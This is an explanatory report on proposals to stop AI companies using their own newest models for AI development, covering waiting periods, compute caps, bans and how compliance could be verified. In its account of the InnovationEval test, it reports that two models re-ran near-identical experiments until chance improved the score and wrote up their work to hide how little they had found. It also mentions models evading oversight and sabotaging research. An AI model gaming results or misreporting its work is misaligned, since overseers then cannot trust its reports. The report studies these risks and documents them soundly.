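# End-use restrictions on internally deployed AI models and their verification

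## Models inside the company that built them

An end-use restriction lets someone possess a thing but forbids certain uses of it. Governments have long placed such restrictions on chemicals and exported machinery. Applied to artificial intelligence, one would let a company keep and run a powerful model but forbid using it for AI development, meaning work that improves the capabilities of future AI models. One form is a fixed waiting period during which the company may not use a finished model to help build its successors. People disagree about which of a company's private uses of its models count as AI development, and about whether anyone outside the company could tell if it broke the rule.

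### Internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. The company's staff and other AI systems that the company runs can use the model, but customers cannot.

Leading AI companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months of safety testing, evaluation and refinement before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic, for example, had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

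The other reason is commercial. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour an AI company has, and a model that does part of their work gives the company a lead it can use to build an even better one. Stix and colleagues expect this advantage to compound. They also expect companies to keep some models off the market for competitive reasons, possibly for as long as those models are in service.

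A model used inside the company that built it can differ considerably from the version later released to customers. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and let them read proprietary code, change experimental code and launch training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot is allowed to do. An internal model may also change continuously, because no customer depends on a stable version. A released product generates user complaints, press coverage and tests by independent researchers, but the public learns about internal use only when the company chooses to disclose it.

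### Training, inference and experiments

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it responds to text. Training adjusts these numbers in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of documents, and developers follow its progress through the loss, a measure of prediction error that falls as the model improves. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that models learn in this second stage to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants.

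Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Every answer to a customer is inference, and it leaves the parameters as they were.

A company runs thousands of experiments between one model and the next. A researcher changes one part of the training recipe, trains a model with and without the change, usually on a small scale, and compares the results. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the ideas that worked into a main training run. A failure at any step can delay the rest.

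A hypothetical working day shows how a company's researchers might use its model. A researcher suspects that reinforcement learning gives too little credit for partly correct solutions to mathematics problems. At nine she describes the idea to the model, which writes the code for a new scoring rule, tests it, and fixes a bug in the script that submits jobs to the company's computing cluster. By eleven the model has launched eight short training runs on a small model, each with a different setting. Meanwhile, a second copy generates several thousand new practice problems with worked solutions and discards those whose answers fail a check. A third copy monitors the eight runs, stops two that have gone wrong, and plots the results of the other six in the late afternoon. One setting slightly outperforms the old rule. The model proposes two follow-up experiments to test whether the gain is real.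 The researcher picks one, and it runs overnight.

Everything the model itself did that day was inference. The runs it launched were training, and they changed the parameters of other models.

The proportions in this example roughly match what OpenAI found when it sorted its researchers' use of coding agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) by type of work. Writing research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January 2026, and by August technical help and the monitoring of runs had grown markedly. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

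### How far the automation has gone

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June the ratio had been below one. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue, and more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

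OpenAI published newer figures in November. Working without human intervention, agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of delegated tasks had also changed, so the rise could reflect stronger models, better choices about what to delegate, or both. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

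Anthropic instead estimates the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude led, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. By this estimate, the share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The estimate relies partly on ratings that Claude produced.

These numbers come from the companies themselves, and most of them measure activity, such as hours of agent runtime, which could go into useless work. The best outside check comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, computing use and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams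 Building AI*, notes that the estimate depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. Readers cannot fully check that judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

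However, two AI models did poorly when tested on whether they could do a whole research project alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the test, called InnovationEval, which the research group Epoch AI built. Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each and no internet access, and asked for a new training technique that would beat a strong baseline. It compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% once Epoch AI allowed for how much its technique slowed training, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated near-identical runs until chance produced a better score, and both wrote up their work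 in ways that hid how little they had found.

The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 still could not fully match the human paper's result, even though the paper was probably in their training data. This suggests that carrying out an idea is a bottleneck as well as having one. However, InnovationEval has so far covered only one innovation, and models did better on a narrower test. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) fixed the research problem in advance, left the coding to a separate agent, and measured only how well a model chose experiments and drew conclusions from them. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. The two results are consistent if models are now very good at bounded pieces of research but poor at carrying a project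 from start to finish.

In the summer of 2026 it was still unclear whether all this had made AI as a whole advance faster. In August the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, collected the available measures. The length of software tasks that models can complete was doubling roughly every seven months. A simple forecasting model from METR predicted that more than 99% of AI research tasks would be automated by 2032, while leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expected full automation by 2028. The evidence on overall capabilities conflicted. Anthropic's benchmarks put its Mythos models on a new and higher trend, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), also from August, compared historical records on seven optimisation problems, including training a small language model called nanoGPT, and found no clear acceleration.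 METR's later finding of a near-doubling at one company is stronger evidence than any of these, at least for well-defined tasks.

By late 2026, AI was doing much of the work of AI development at two leading companies. People still provided most of the direction, though this may be changing. OpenAI's researchers sampled some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited those to humans, but said that the company's coding agent had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

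### Rules on models, inputs and uses

A government that wanted to slow this process could aim at several different things.

A rule could apply to the model itself and bar a company from building or keeping one above a certain level of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a similar approach, in which companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the exchange of data but noted that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

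A rule could instead restrict the inputs to AI development, especially computing power. It might cap the processor-hours used in training, or limit who can buy advanced chips, as American export controls already do.

An end-use restriction limits what a company may use a model for, without limiting the model itself or the chips it runs on. The company may run the model on as many processors as it likes, for customers or for cancer research, but not to develop AI. This rule is harder to check than the other two. An inspector (anyone outside the company's chain of command whose job is to check compliance) can test a model's capabilities or count chips, but inspecting them doesn't show what the company used them for.

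Some people still want such a rule because it would keep most of a model's benefits while slowing the loop in which AI improves AI. They hope to gain time for safety research and for defences against new capabilities without cutting off public access to existing models. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI development. IFP proposed a specific meaning for "pace", under which experts would specify which automated research activities pose severe risks. Past a set threshold, the government would encourage companies to move staff and computing power from those activities into wider use of existing models or into safety work.

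When a company restricts work on one model, it may shift the computing resources to its other models. On 7 August 2026, after early signs that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI confined work on that model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the workloads OpenAI analysed, all of which were reinforcement learning. The allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop, so the total for those workloads barely changed. OpenAI's restriction concerned security, so it is only loosely comparable to an end-use restriction, but it suggests that researchers banned from using one model for AI development would return to the next best model. The ban would then slow them only to the extent that the second model is less useful for that work.

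That difference may be worth a lot to a company, so a company under an end-use restriction would have a strong reason to cheat. The Rundown AI describes an OpenAI survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the most advanced agents.

### Verification

Verification means giving one party justified confidence that another is complying with a rule. That confidence has to rest on evidence that would probably look different if the other party were cheating, so a company's assurance is not enough by itself. Verification does not require certainty, and the level of confidence needed depends on how much harm a violation would do and how soon the checking party could respond.

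In the first of two settings, a government checks companies under its own jurisdiction. It can demand documents, question staff under penalty of perjury, protect employees who report violations, and fine or prosecute offenders. IFP considers that domestic enforcement may be feasible today through legal threats alone, without new technology. The government must still know where to look, and oversight of AI lags behind that of other dangerous industries. Kwon and Casper observe that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, while AI regulators cannot reliably and independently determine which internal models exist or what companies do with them.

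In the second setting, states check each other. Each side would want far stronger evidence than a domestic regulator needs, because no court can compel a foreign laboratory to open its files, and a state that secretly let its companies carry on could gain a decisive lead. For this purpose, IFP recommends public investment in verification technology, including a data centre built so that outsiders can verify everything that runs in it. A country that restricts only its own companies may put them at a disadvantage against foreign rivals, a concern IFP raises about American companies and their Chinese competitors. A domestic rule may not last long if nobody can check what the other country's companies are doing.

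## Proposed and existing limits on what a lab may do with its own model

No law in California, New York or the European Union forbids an AI company to use its own model to build a better one. Both states require large developers to publish information about risks, and the EU also requires them to reduce some of those risks. All stricter limits are proposals, except for one voluntary experiment at Anthropic. Its chief executive announced the experiment on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay in which he also asked Congress for a much longer waiting period.

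The possible rules, from weakest to strongest, are:

| Rule | Who must comply | What it forbids | For how long | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Large AI developers | Concealing certain risks, but no use of a model | Permanently | Legislature |
| Human approval | The company's staff and AI agents | Going ahead without a person's consent | Until the person agrees | A manager or an agency |
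| Waiting period | The developer of a much stronger model | Using that model for AI development | 60 to 90 days as proposed; 14 days at Anthropic | Legislature and agency; Anthropic for its own trial |
| Reallocation | Large AI companies | Putting more than a set share of resources into the riskiest research | As long as the danger lasts | Government, with expert advice |
| Standing ban | Companies, or everyone in the countries that join | AI development by strong models, or all AI development | Indefinitely | Legislature or treaty members |

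### Disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directly addresses internal use. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months by default.

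SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Rapid AI development alone does not count. A company could let a model do all its research and still comply if it assessed and reported the dangers. However, the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own published framework. If Anthropic wrote its promised waiting period into its framework, the promise would gain some legal force.

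New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, both states require a safety framework and system cards, which are published reports on a particular model's abilities and risks. Anthropic wants the law to also require regular reports on a company's overall risks, with a published review by an independent evaluator. A proposed legal framework on Anthropic's website would make automated research a separate risk category where it could worsen the dangers from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

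The EU's AI Act forbids some uses of AI, such as social scoring, but not its use in AI development. Companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Most of these duties begin when a company places a model on the EU market, so its duties for a model it never releases are less clear. Kwon and Casper count this kind of ambiguity among the main gaps in the regulation of internal deployment.

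Amodei's proposals would close part of this gap in the United States. He wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model (one at or beyond the current limit of AI capabilities) or deploying it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. He would let states set stricter rules in most areas, with federal law as "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). IFP also wants Congress to require openness about how companies manage the risks of automated research, and to protect employees who report problems. It favours measures that would be worth having even if automated research proved harmless, and disclosure is a good example.

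Disclosure leaves every use of a model lawful, but a government that meant to enforce anything stricter would need the information.

### Human approval

A stricter rule would let a company use its model for AI development only after a person had given approval. The approval might cover the model as a whole or each task separately.

Approval of a whole model resembles a licence. Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training and deployment, as well as commercial releases, when they pose an unacceptable risk to the public. A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports this power on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. However, Lifland expects disputed judgements to be unavoidable because the science of risk assessment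 is so immature.

Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, according to a passage of the essay quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic made this decision itself, whereas an agency with the power to block deployment would make such decisions for it.

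A rule requiring human approval for each piece of work would target what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human intervention or understanding. He says AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. The rule would change little at present, because people still choose most experiments. The researcher in the hypothetical working day described earlier, who picked one of the model's two suggestions and let it run overnight, would already comply.

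The rule would begin to matter as agents did more of the work, but by then the approvals might be less informed. In August, OpenAI's agents were already doing about three workdays of work for each human workday. A person who has to approve far more work than she can read will probably approve most of it unread, so a record of her consent would not show that she understood what she had agreed to.

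### Amodei's waiting period

AI companies have used models in their research for years, for example to write code that filters training data or to make the arithmetic on their chips more efficient. Amodei does not want to forbid all of this. To separate such routine help from full recursive self-improvement, he proposes a waiting period before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

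Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the proposal in full. It applies to a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities", but the passage includes no margin or test for determining this. The model "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models" during a waiting period, which would be "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially". A qualified agency could increase the period substantially.

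Amodei calls the waiting period a "control rod", after the rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. If each model must wait 60 days before it can help build the next, no more than about six can follow one another in a year, however fast the research goes. The maximum is four with a 90-day wait and 26 with a 14-day wait. Companies now produce far fewer than 26 major generations a year, so for now a 14-day wait would not limit that number and would only delay researchers' use of each new model by two weeks.

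A separate part of Amodei's plan, distinct from the waiting period, concerns whether companies may train or deploy new models at all. Johnson reports that Amodei considered limiting computing power for AI research and blocking new models that lack matching safeguards, and prefers the second method because it rewards companies for making their models safer. Amodei suggested that Congress could empower a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to decide when a pause is warranted.

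### Anthropic's 14-day trial

For 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will keep that model out of "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". This is shorter than the 60 to 90 days that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended for the industry. Amodei described the 14-day limit as an experiment and said the company might lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

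Under the promise, Anthropic may from the first day sell access to the new model, have it look for security flaws or use it for safety research, so long as the aim is not to make future models more capable. Older models can continue to do AI development throughout the 14 days. Taken literally, the promise starts the 14 days only when training ends, so it does not cover researchers' use of an unfinished version during training.

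Amodei's two-sentence commitment gives no start date, lists no exceptions and does not mention an outside check. Outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture work inside Anthropic and could in principle check compliance. In the same essay, Amodei postponed the pretraining of Anthropic's next model from November to January at the earliest, so the first test of the commitment may not come until well into 2027, unless a model Anthropic has already pretrained qualifies sooner.

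Anthropic's promise also binds only Anthropic. If it released a model on the first day of the wait, a customer could use that model for AI development before Anthropic's own researchers did. Amodei's proposed law seems to avoid this, because it restricts what anyone may use the model for. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a forum post on ways to slow AI development, also distinguishes rules that apply only inside the developer from "uniform" rules that cover outside users too.

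### How much delay it would bring

The AI Futures Project estimated the effects by simulating how AI development might speed up as models take over the research. Lifland reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the later automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day version would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if it stayed in place throughout the acceleration.

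The estimates for the longer wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, assumptions Lifland calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company could shorten the delay by releasing a series of improvements, each too small to start the waiting period. Both figures are medians of very wide distributions, and Lifland describes them as highly uncertain.

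Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate how long the rule would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Their result helps to explain Lifland's numbers but doesn't independently support them, since both depend on the same simulation. The total delay exceeds a single wait because several generations of models have to wait in turn. Each 60-day wait adds less than 60 days because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

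Restricting the use of a finished model seems to slow AI development more than postponing the training of the next one. In the AI Futures simulation, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continued. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. Even so, the 14-day wait before using a finished model seems to slow development more, provided that it lasts through many generations of models.

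### Whether 14 days is too short

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers the 14-day promise so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He supposes that Anthropic could no longer stop AI after six more generations of Claude, and that all progress ceases during each wait. The six waits would then add up to 84 days. He thinks fewer than six generations may well be enough. The assumption that progress ceases is also generous, since Anthropic's researchers will keep working with older models. Gould and Bostock found 37 days, less than half his total.

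Amodei argued in September that even an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that his waiting period would add far less time than that. Lifland considers 60 to 90 days a good first step but wants a longer period. He also disagrees with Amodei about what a domestic rule could achieve. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States would probably need an international agreement.

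The reasons for starting small are partly competitive. Amodei writes that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and The Straits Times connects the short trial to pressure from investors. A company that waited 90 days alone might fall behind a rival that did not wait. Amodei thinks it would then lose influence as well as market share, because a leading company can set an example that others feel pressure to follow. Häggström rejects making a delay conditional on what competitors do, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome. They disagree about whether the world would be safer if Anthropic slowed down and its rivals took the lead.

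The 90-day wait probably hurts a company's competitive position less than its length suggests. If researchers can work almost as well with the previous model, the company loses little ground, but the rule also achieves little. The wait becomes both useful and a competitive disadvantage when each new model is far better at research than the last.

*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals the AI Futures Project published shortly after the employees' open letter, notes that a limit on using AI in research could be easier to agree on. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly can accept the limit because they would expect it to hardly slow anything. People who expect a rapid acceleration would get the largest delay in the cases that worry them most.

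A short trial can also show whether the rule works in practice. Anthropic will have to decide which models qualify, keep its researchers from using them for the forbidden work, and settle doubtful cases. Lifland welcomes the 14 days partly as practice. The practice will be much more useful if Anthropic publishes what it learns, including any breaches.

### Other ways to set the clock

The AI Futures Project had already suggested a much longer wait, giving the example of a rule that only models trained at least nine months earlier could carry out or assist AI development. Auditors inside the companies would look at what a model was doing and decide whether the rule covered it. Ideally, testing, safety research and monitoring would be exempt, but the group would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them.

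If a company had to wait nine months before using a new model for AI development, the public would probably get access before the company's researchers, reversing today's usual order. The company would have good reason to sell the model during the wait, and outsiders would have time to discover its faults. The wait would also delay any opportunity for a model capable of sabotaging AI research to do so.

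Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, would make that order compulsory. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reports that he supports Amodei's waiting period but wants it to start when the company releases the model to the public. He argues that releasing a model is risky, because users may get around its safeguards, but that letting it build its successor is riskier still, so a company that does not trust its safeguards enough to release a model should not let it build a successor. Patel's rule would also give inspectors a public starting date. But a company eager to start the waiting period might release a model before its safeguards were ready.

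A different design restricts more and may be easier to check. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes one version, in which a company could use a new model only for safety testing during a fixed waiting period. The legislature would first set the period at ten days and might later raise it to 90. The period would begin when the company sent an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact parameters. Any change to the parameters produces a different fingerprint, so the company could not later substitute another model.

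This design addresses the series of small improvements that Amodei's wording might allow. The rule covers a model family as soon as any version is substantially more capable than the last model that completed its wait, so small improvements add up until one of them starts a new wait. The rule also covers unfinished versions, although the company may continue to train them. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named version early to respond to a specific incident, for instance when a harmful model is already causing damage and the company has just trained one that could counter it.

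An inspector checking Anthropic's trial would have to find out what researchers were trying to achieve with the model. Under annawang's rule, almost any internal use beyond safety testing would be a violation, so the inspector would mostly need to know whether the model had run and whether the testing was genuine. But the company would also lose the new model's help with security, customer support and other work during the wait.

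### Moving computing power and staff

A government could reduce the resources that go into AI development instead of keeping one model out of it. IFP's reallocation plan, described earlier, is an "if-then" rule that takes effect only once automated research crosses a danger threshold. Companies could then put the freed resources into new applications, such as DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold, or into helping society withstand new AI capabilities.

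IFP has not set the thresholds. It suggests they might concern research above a certain speed or into particular kinds of capability, and it wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write guidelines for managing rapid improvement. The government would offer incentives, so the proposal currently forbids nothing. IFP also says AI could still improve much faster than today under its plan. It mainly wants to avoid a world in which a leap like the one to Anthropic's Mythos models happens every day. The proposal is therefore milder than its place in the ranking suggests, though a government that turned the incentives into limits could slow research far more than a short waiting period would.

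The AI Futures Project suggested numerical limits. A company might have to spend at least 70% of its computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety research that it publishes, leaving 5% for anything else. Because the research must be published, auditors would not have to distinguish safety research from AI development. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would fund the work alone but have to share the results with its competitors.

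A newer version relies on a single cap, under which work that improves capabilities could take up no more than 15% of a company's computing power. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the rapid acceleration of AI by a year. In their example, capabilities research takes 64% of a company's computing power before any limit, so the cap would cut it by about three quarters. They admit that this research is hard to define precisely, and they count any work with some positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety.

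A cap slows research at once, while a waiting period has more effect later, when the newest models contribute more, so elifland and romeo would ideally combine the two. Comparing each measure on its own, they rate caps as equal to or slightly better than waiting periods, but they consider the difference small enough that the choice should depend on which is more feasible.

Anthropic has moved staff without a rule requiring it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company transferred dozens of technical employees from its core capability teams to safety and security work in recent months. More than 100 others are now following, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. The effect on AI development is hard to judge from these numbers because AI agents now do much of the work and can continue with fewer people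 overseeing them. A rule that counted only staff would not cover the agents' work.

### A standing ban

A standing ban has no fixed end date. In the narrowest kind, which elifland and romeo call a freeze, the government picks a level of capability, and no model above it may do AI development. Weaker models could still help, and companies could use the stronger ones for everything else. In a stricter form, which the AI Futures Project mentions as an extreme, people would have to do AI development without any help from AI.

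The AI Futures Project has also proposed a temporary pause on all improvement of frontier models, including internal ones. To enforce it, the government could require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. This rule would be simple to state, but people could still make inference more efficient, and companies might prepare training data for when the pause ends. Lifland now favours pausing AI development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement.

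Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes that companies can build it safely. On the first point, the AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. That argument supports some delay, but it offers little reassurance about a ban lasting years, during which China could catch up on its own.

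The furthest-reaching proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. These restrictions would last until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risk. People could keep using today's safe applications.

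The treaty goes beyond an end-use restriction because it forbids the research itself, whether a person or a model does it. Under a waiting period or a freeze, the legality of an experiment could depend on whether a researcher designed it with last year's model or the new one. An inspector would have to establish which model she used and whether that use counted as AI development.

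## What counts as using a model for AI development

An end-use restriction could define the forbidden use by the user's intent, the kind of work the model does, or the result. The choice matters because much of an AI company's work serves both customers and researchers. In seven of the eight ordinary cases below, whether the use is forbidden depends on which definition applies.

### Three definitions

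Under a purpose rule, nobody may use a restricted model with the intention of improving the capabilities of a future AI model, even if the attempt fails. Use that improves a future model's capabilities by accident does not break the rule.

People often have several reasons for a task, so the drafter of an end-use restriction has to decide how strong the forbidden reason must be for the restriction to apply. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, for example, giving an outsider access to a model does not count as deploying it if the "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate that model. If an end-use restriction used the word "primary", a company could use its new model to speed up training as long as the main reason was to serve customers. Without that word, even a slight wish to help research would make the whole task unlawful.

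The drafter of a purpose rule must also decide whose intention counts. An agent may split a research project into hundreds of small requests to the restricted model, most of which will contain no hint of the project. A workable rule would judge each request by the intention of the person who assigned the overall project.

Under an activity rule, nobody may use a restricted model for any task on a published list, whatever the reason. The list for the cases below has four entries:

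- designing or changing a model's internal structure or training method
- writing, repairing or speeding up software that training runs use
- producing or selecting training data
- planning, running or analysing training experiments

Under an effect rule, a company violates the restriction if its use of the restricted model makes a later model materially more capable than it would otherwise have been. The word "materially" excludes trivial help. Applying the rule requires comparing the later model with one that the company never built.

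### Eight cases

In each case, someone at the company uses a new model during its waiting period. The effect rule cannot be applied without knowing the eventual outcome, so the assumed facts include it, even though nobody would know it at the time.

| Use of the new model | Assumed facts | Purpose | Activity | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chip code | An engineer wants cheaper answers for customers. Training runs use the same routine, and the company spends the savings on a longer run. | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
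| Filtering training data | The model writes code to remove duplicate pages. It works no better than the old code. | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Generating training data | The model writes mathematics problems, and its successor learns from them. | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Debugging a training run | The model finds a fault that staff would have found a day later. | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
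| Designing a new training method | The method fails when researchers try it at scale. | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Alignment research | A training method meant to make models honest also makes them better at long tasks. | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Fixing a customer product | The model repairs a crash in software that training runs also use. Later models gain nothing. | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
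| Answering a general mathematics question | A researcher needs the answer for a training method, which works. | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |

The chip engineer's purpose is to serve customers, so she complies with the purpose rule even though her work also helps the next model. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei counts such work among a company's "mundane and unremarkable activities", but that description may not hold once models are much stronger. IFP reports that Anthropic's models are already significantly better than people at speeding up AI training, given the same amount of time.

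Filtering the data to get cleaner text breaks the purpose rule because the team does it to make a better model. The rule would allow a filter that removes instructions for making pathogens, although the code might be nearly identical.

Whether debugging breaks the effect rule depends on how good the company's staff are. In this case they would have found the fault on their own a day later, so the finished model is the same either way. If they would have missed it, the same request would have saved the training run and broken the rule.

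A worse weakness of the effect rule is that it permits AI development that fails. It would have allowed Fable 5's project in Epoch AI's test because the training method didn't work, even though the project was entirely AI development. A company could have its new model try a hundred methods and would be in breach only for the ones that worked.

In the customer-product case, the shared software runs trained models, both to answer customers' requests and to generate the practice attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. The second use alone brings the repair under the activity rule. The company could avoid this by keeping separate copies of the software for customers and research, but it would then have to maintain both.

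The mathematics question is the only case that the activity rule allows. Proving an inequality is not specific to AI development, and if the rule's list included mathematics, the model could not be used for mathematics at all. But the researcher intends to use the answer in a training method that improves the next model.

The alignment case needs longer treatment, because most proposals would permit that work.

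### Fit and evidence

The purpose rule fits the aim of an end-use restriction best. It forbids even a failed attempt to design a training method, and it lets the engineer save customers money. The Chemical Weapons Convention also relies on a purpose test, since many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. However, an intention may leave no trace. The mathematics question would read the same if a customer had sent it. Software can sort stored prompts by apparent purpose, but a company that wanted to cheat could keep its real purpose out of them.

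Activities are easier to verify than purposes because they leave more evidence, such as edited files, new data sets and launched runs. An inspector could establish that the model changed the training software without having to find out why. But a rule based on activities forbids even harmless repairs to that software, and it permits mathematics that is useful for AI development. A company could also work around a list of forbidden activities by having the new model devise a general algorithm and an older model fit it into the training code.

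The effect rule comes closest to measuring what people fear, but nobody can apply it in time. Anthropic's 14-day wait would normally end before the company had trained the next model. Even then, the effect would be hard to measure. METR could estimate Anthropic's overall speed-up only within a wide range, and isolating the contribution of one piece of chip code would be much harder. Staff also could not tell in advance which uses were lawful.

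A list of activities, with a purpose clause to cover unlisted work, would probably be better than any single definition. Inspectors could routinely check for the listed activities. The purpose clause would make clear to employees what the company must not do, and a prosecutor could bring a case under it if an email revealed a plan to get around the list.

### The wording of bills and promises

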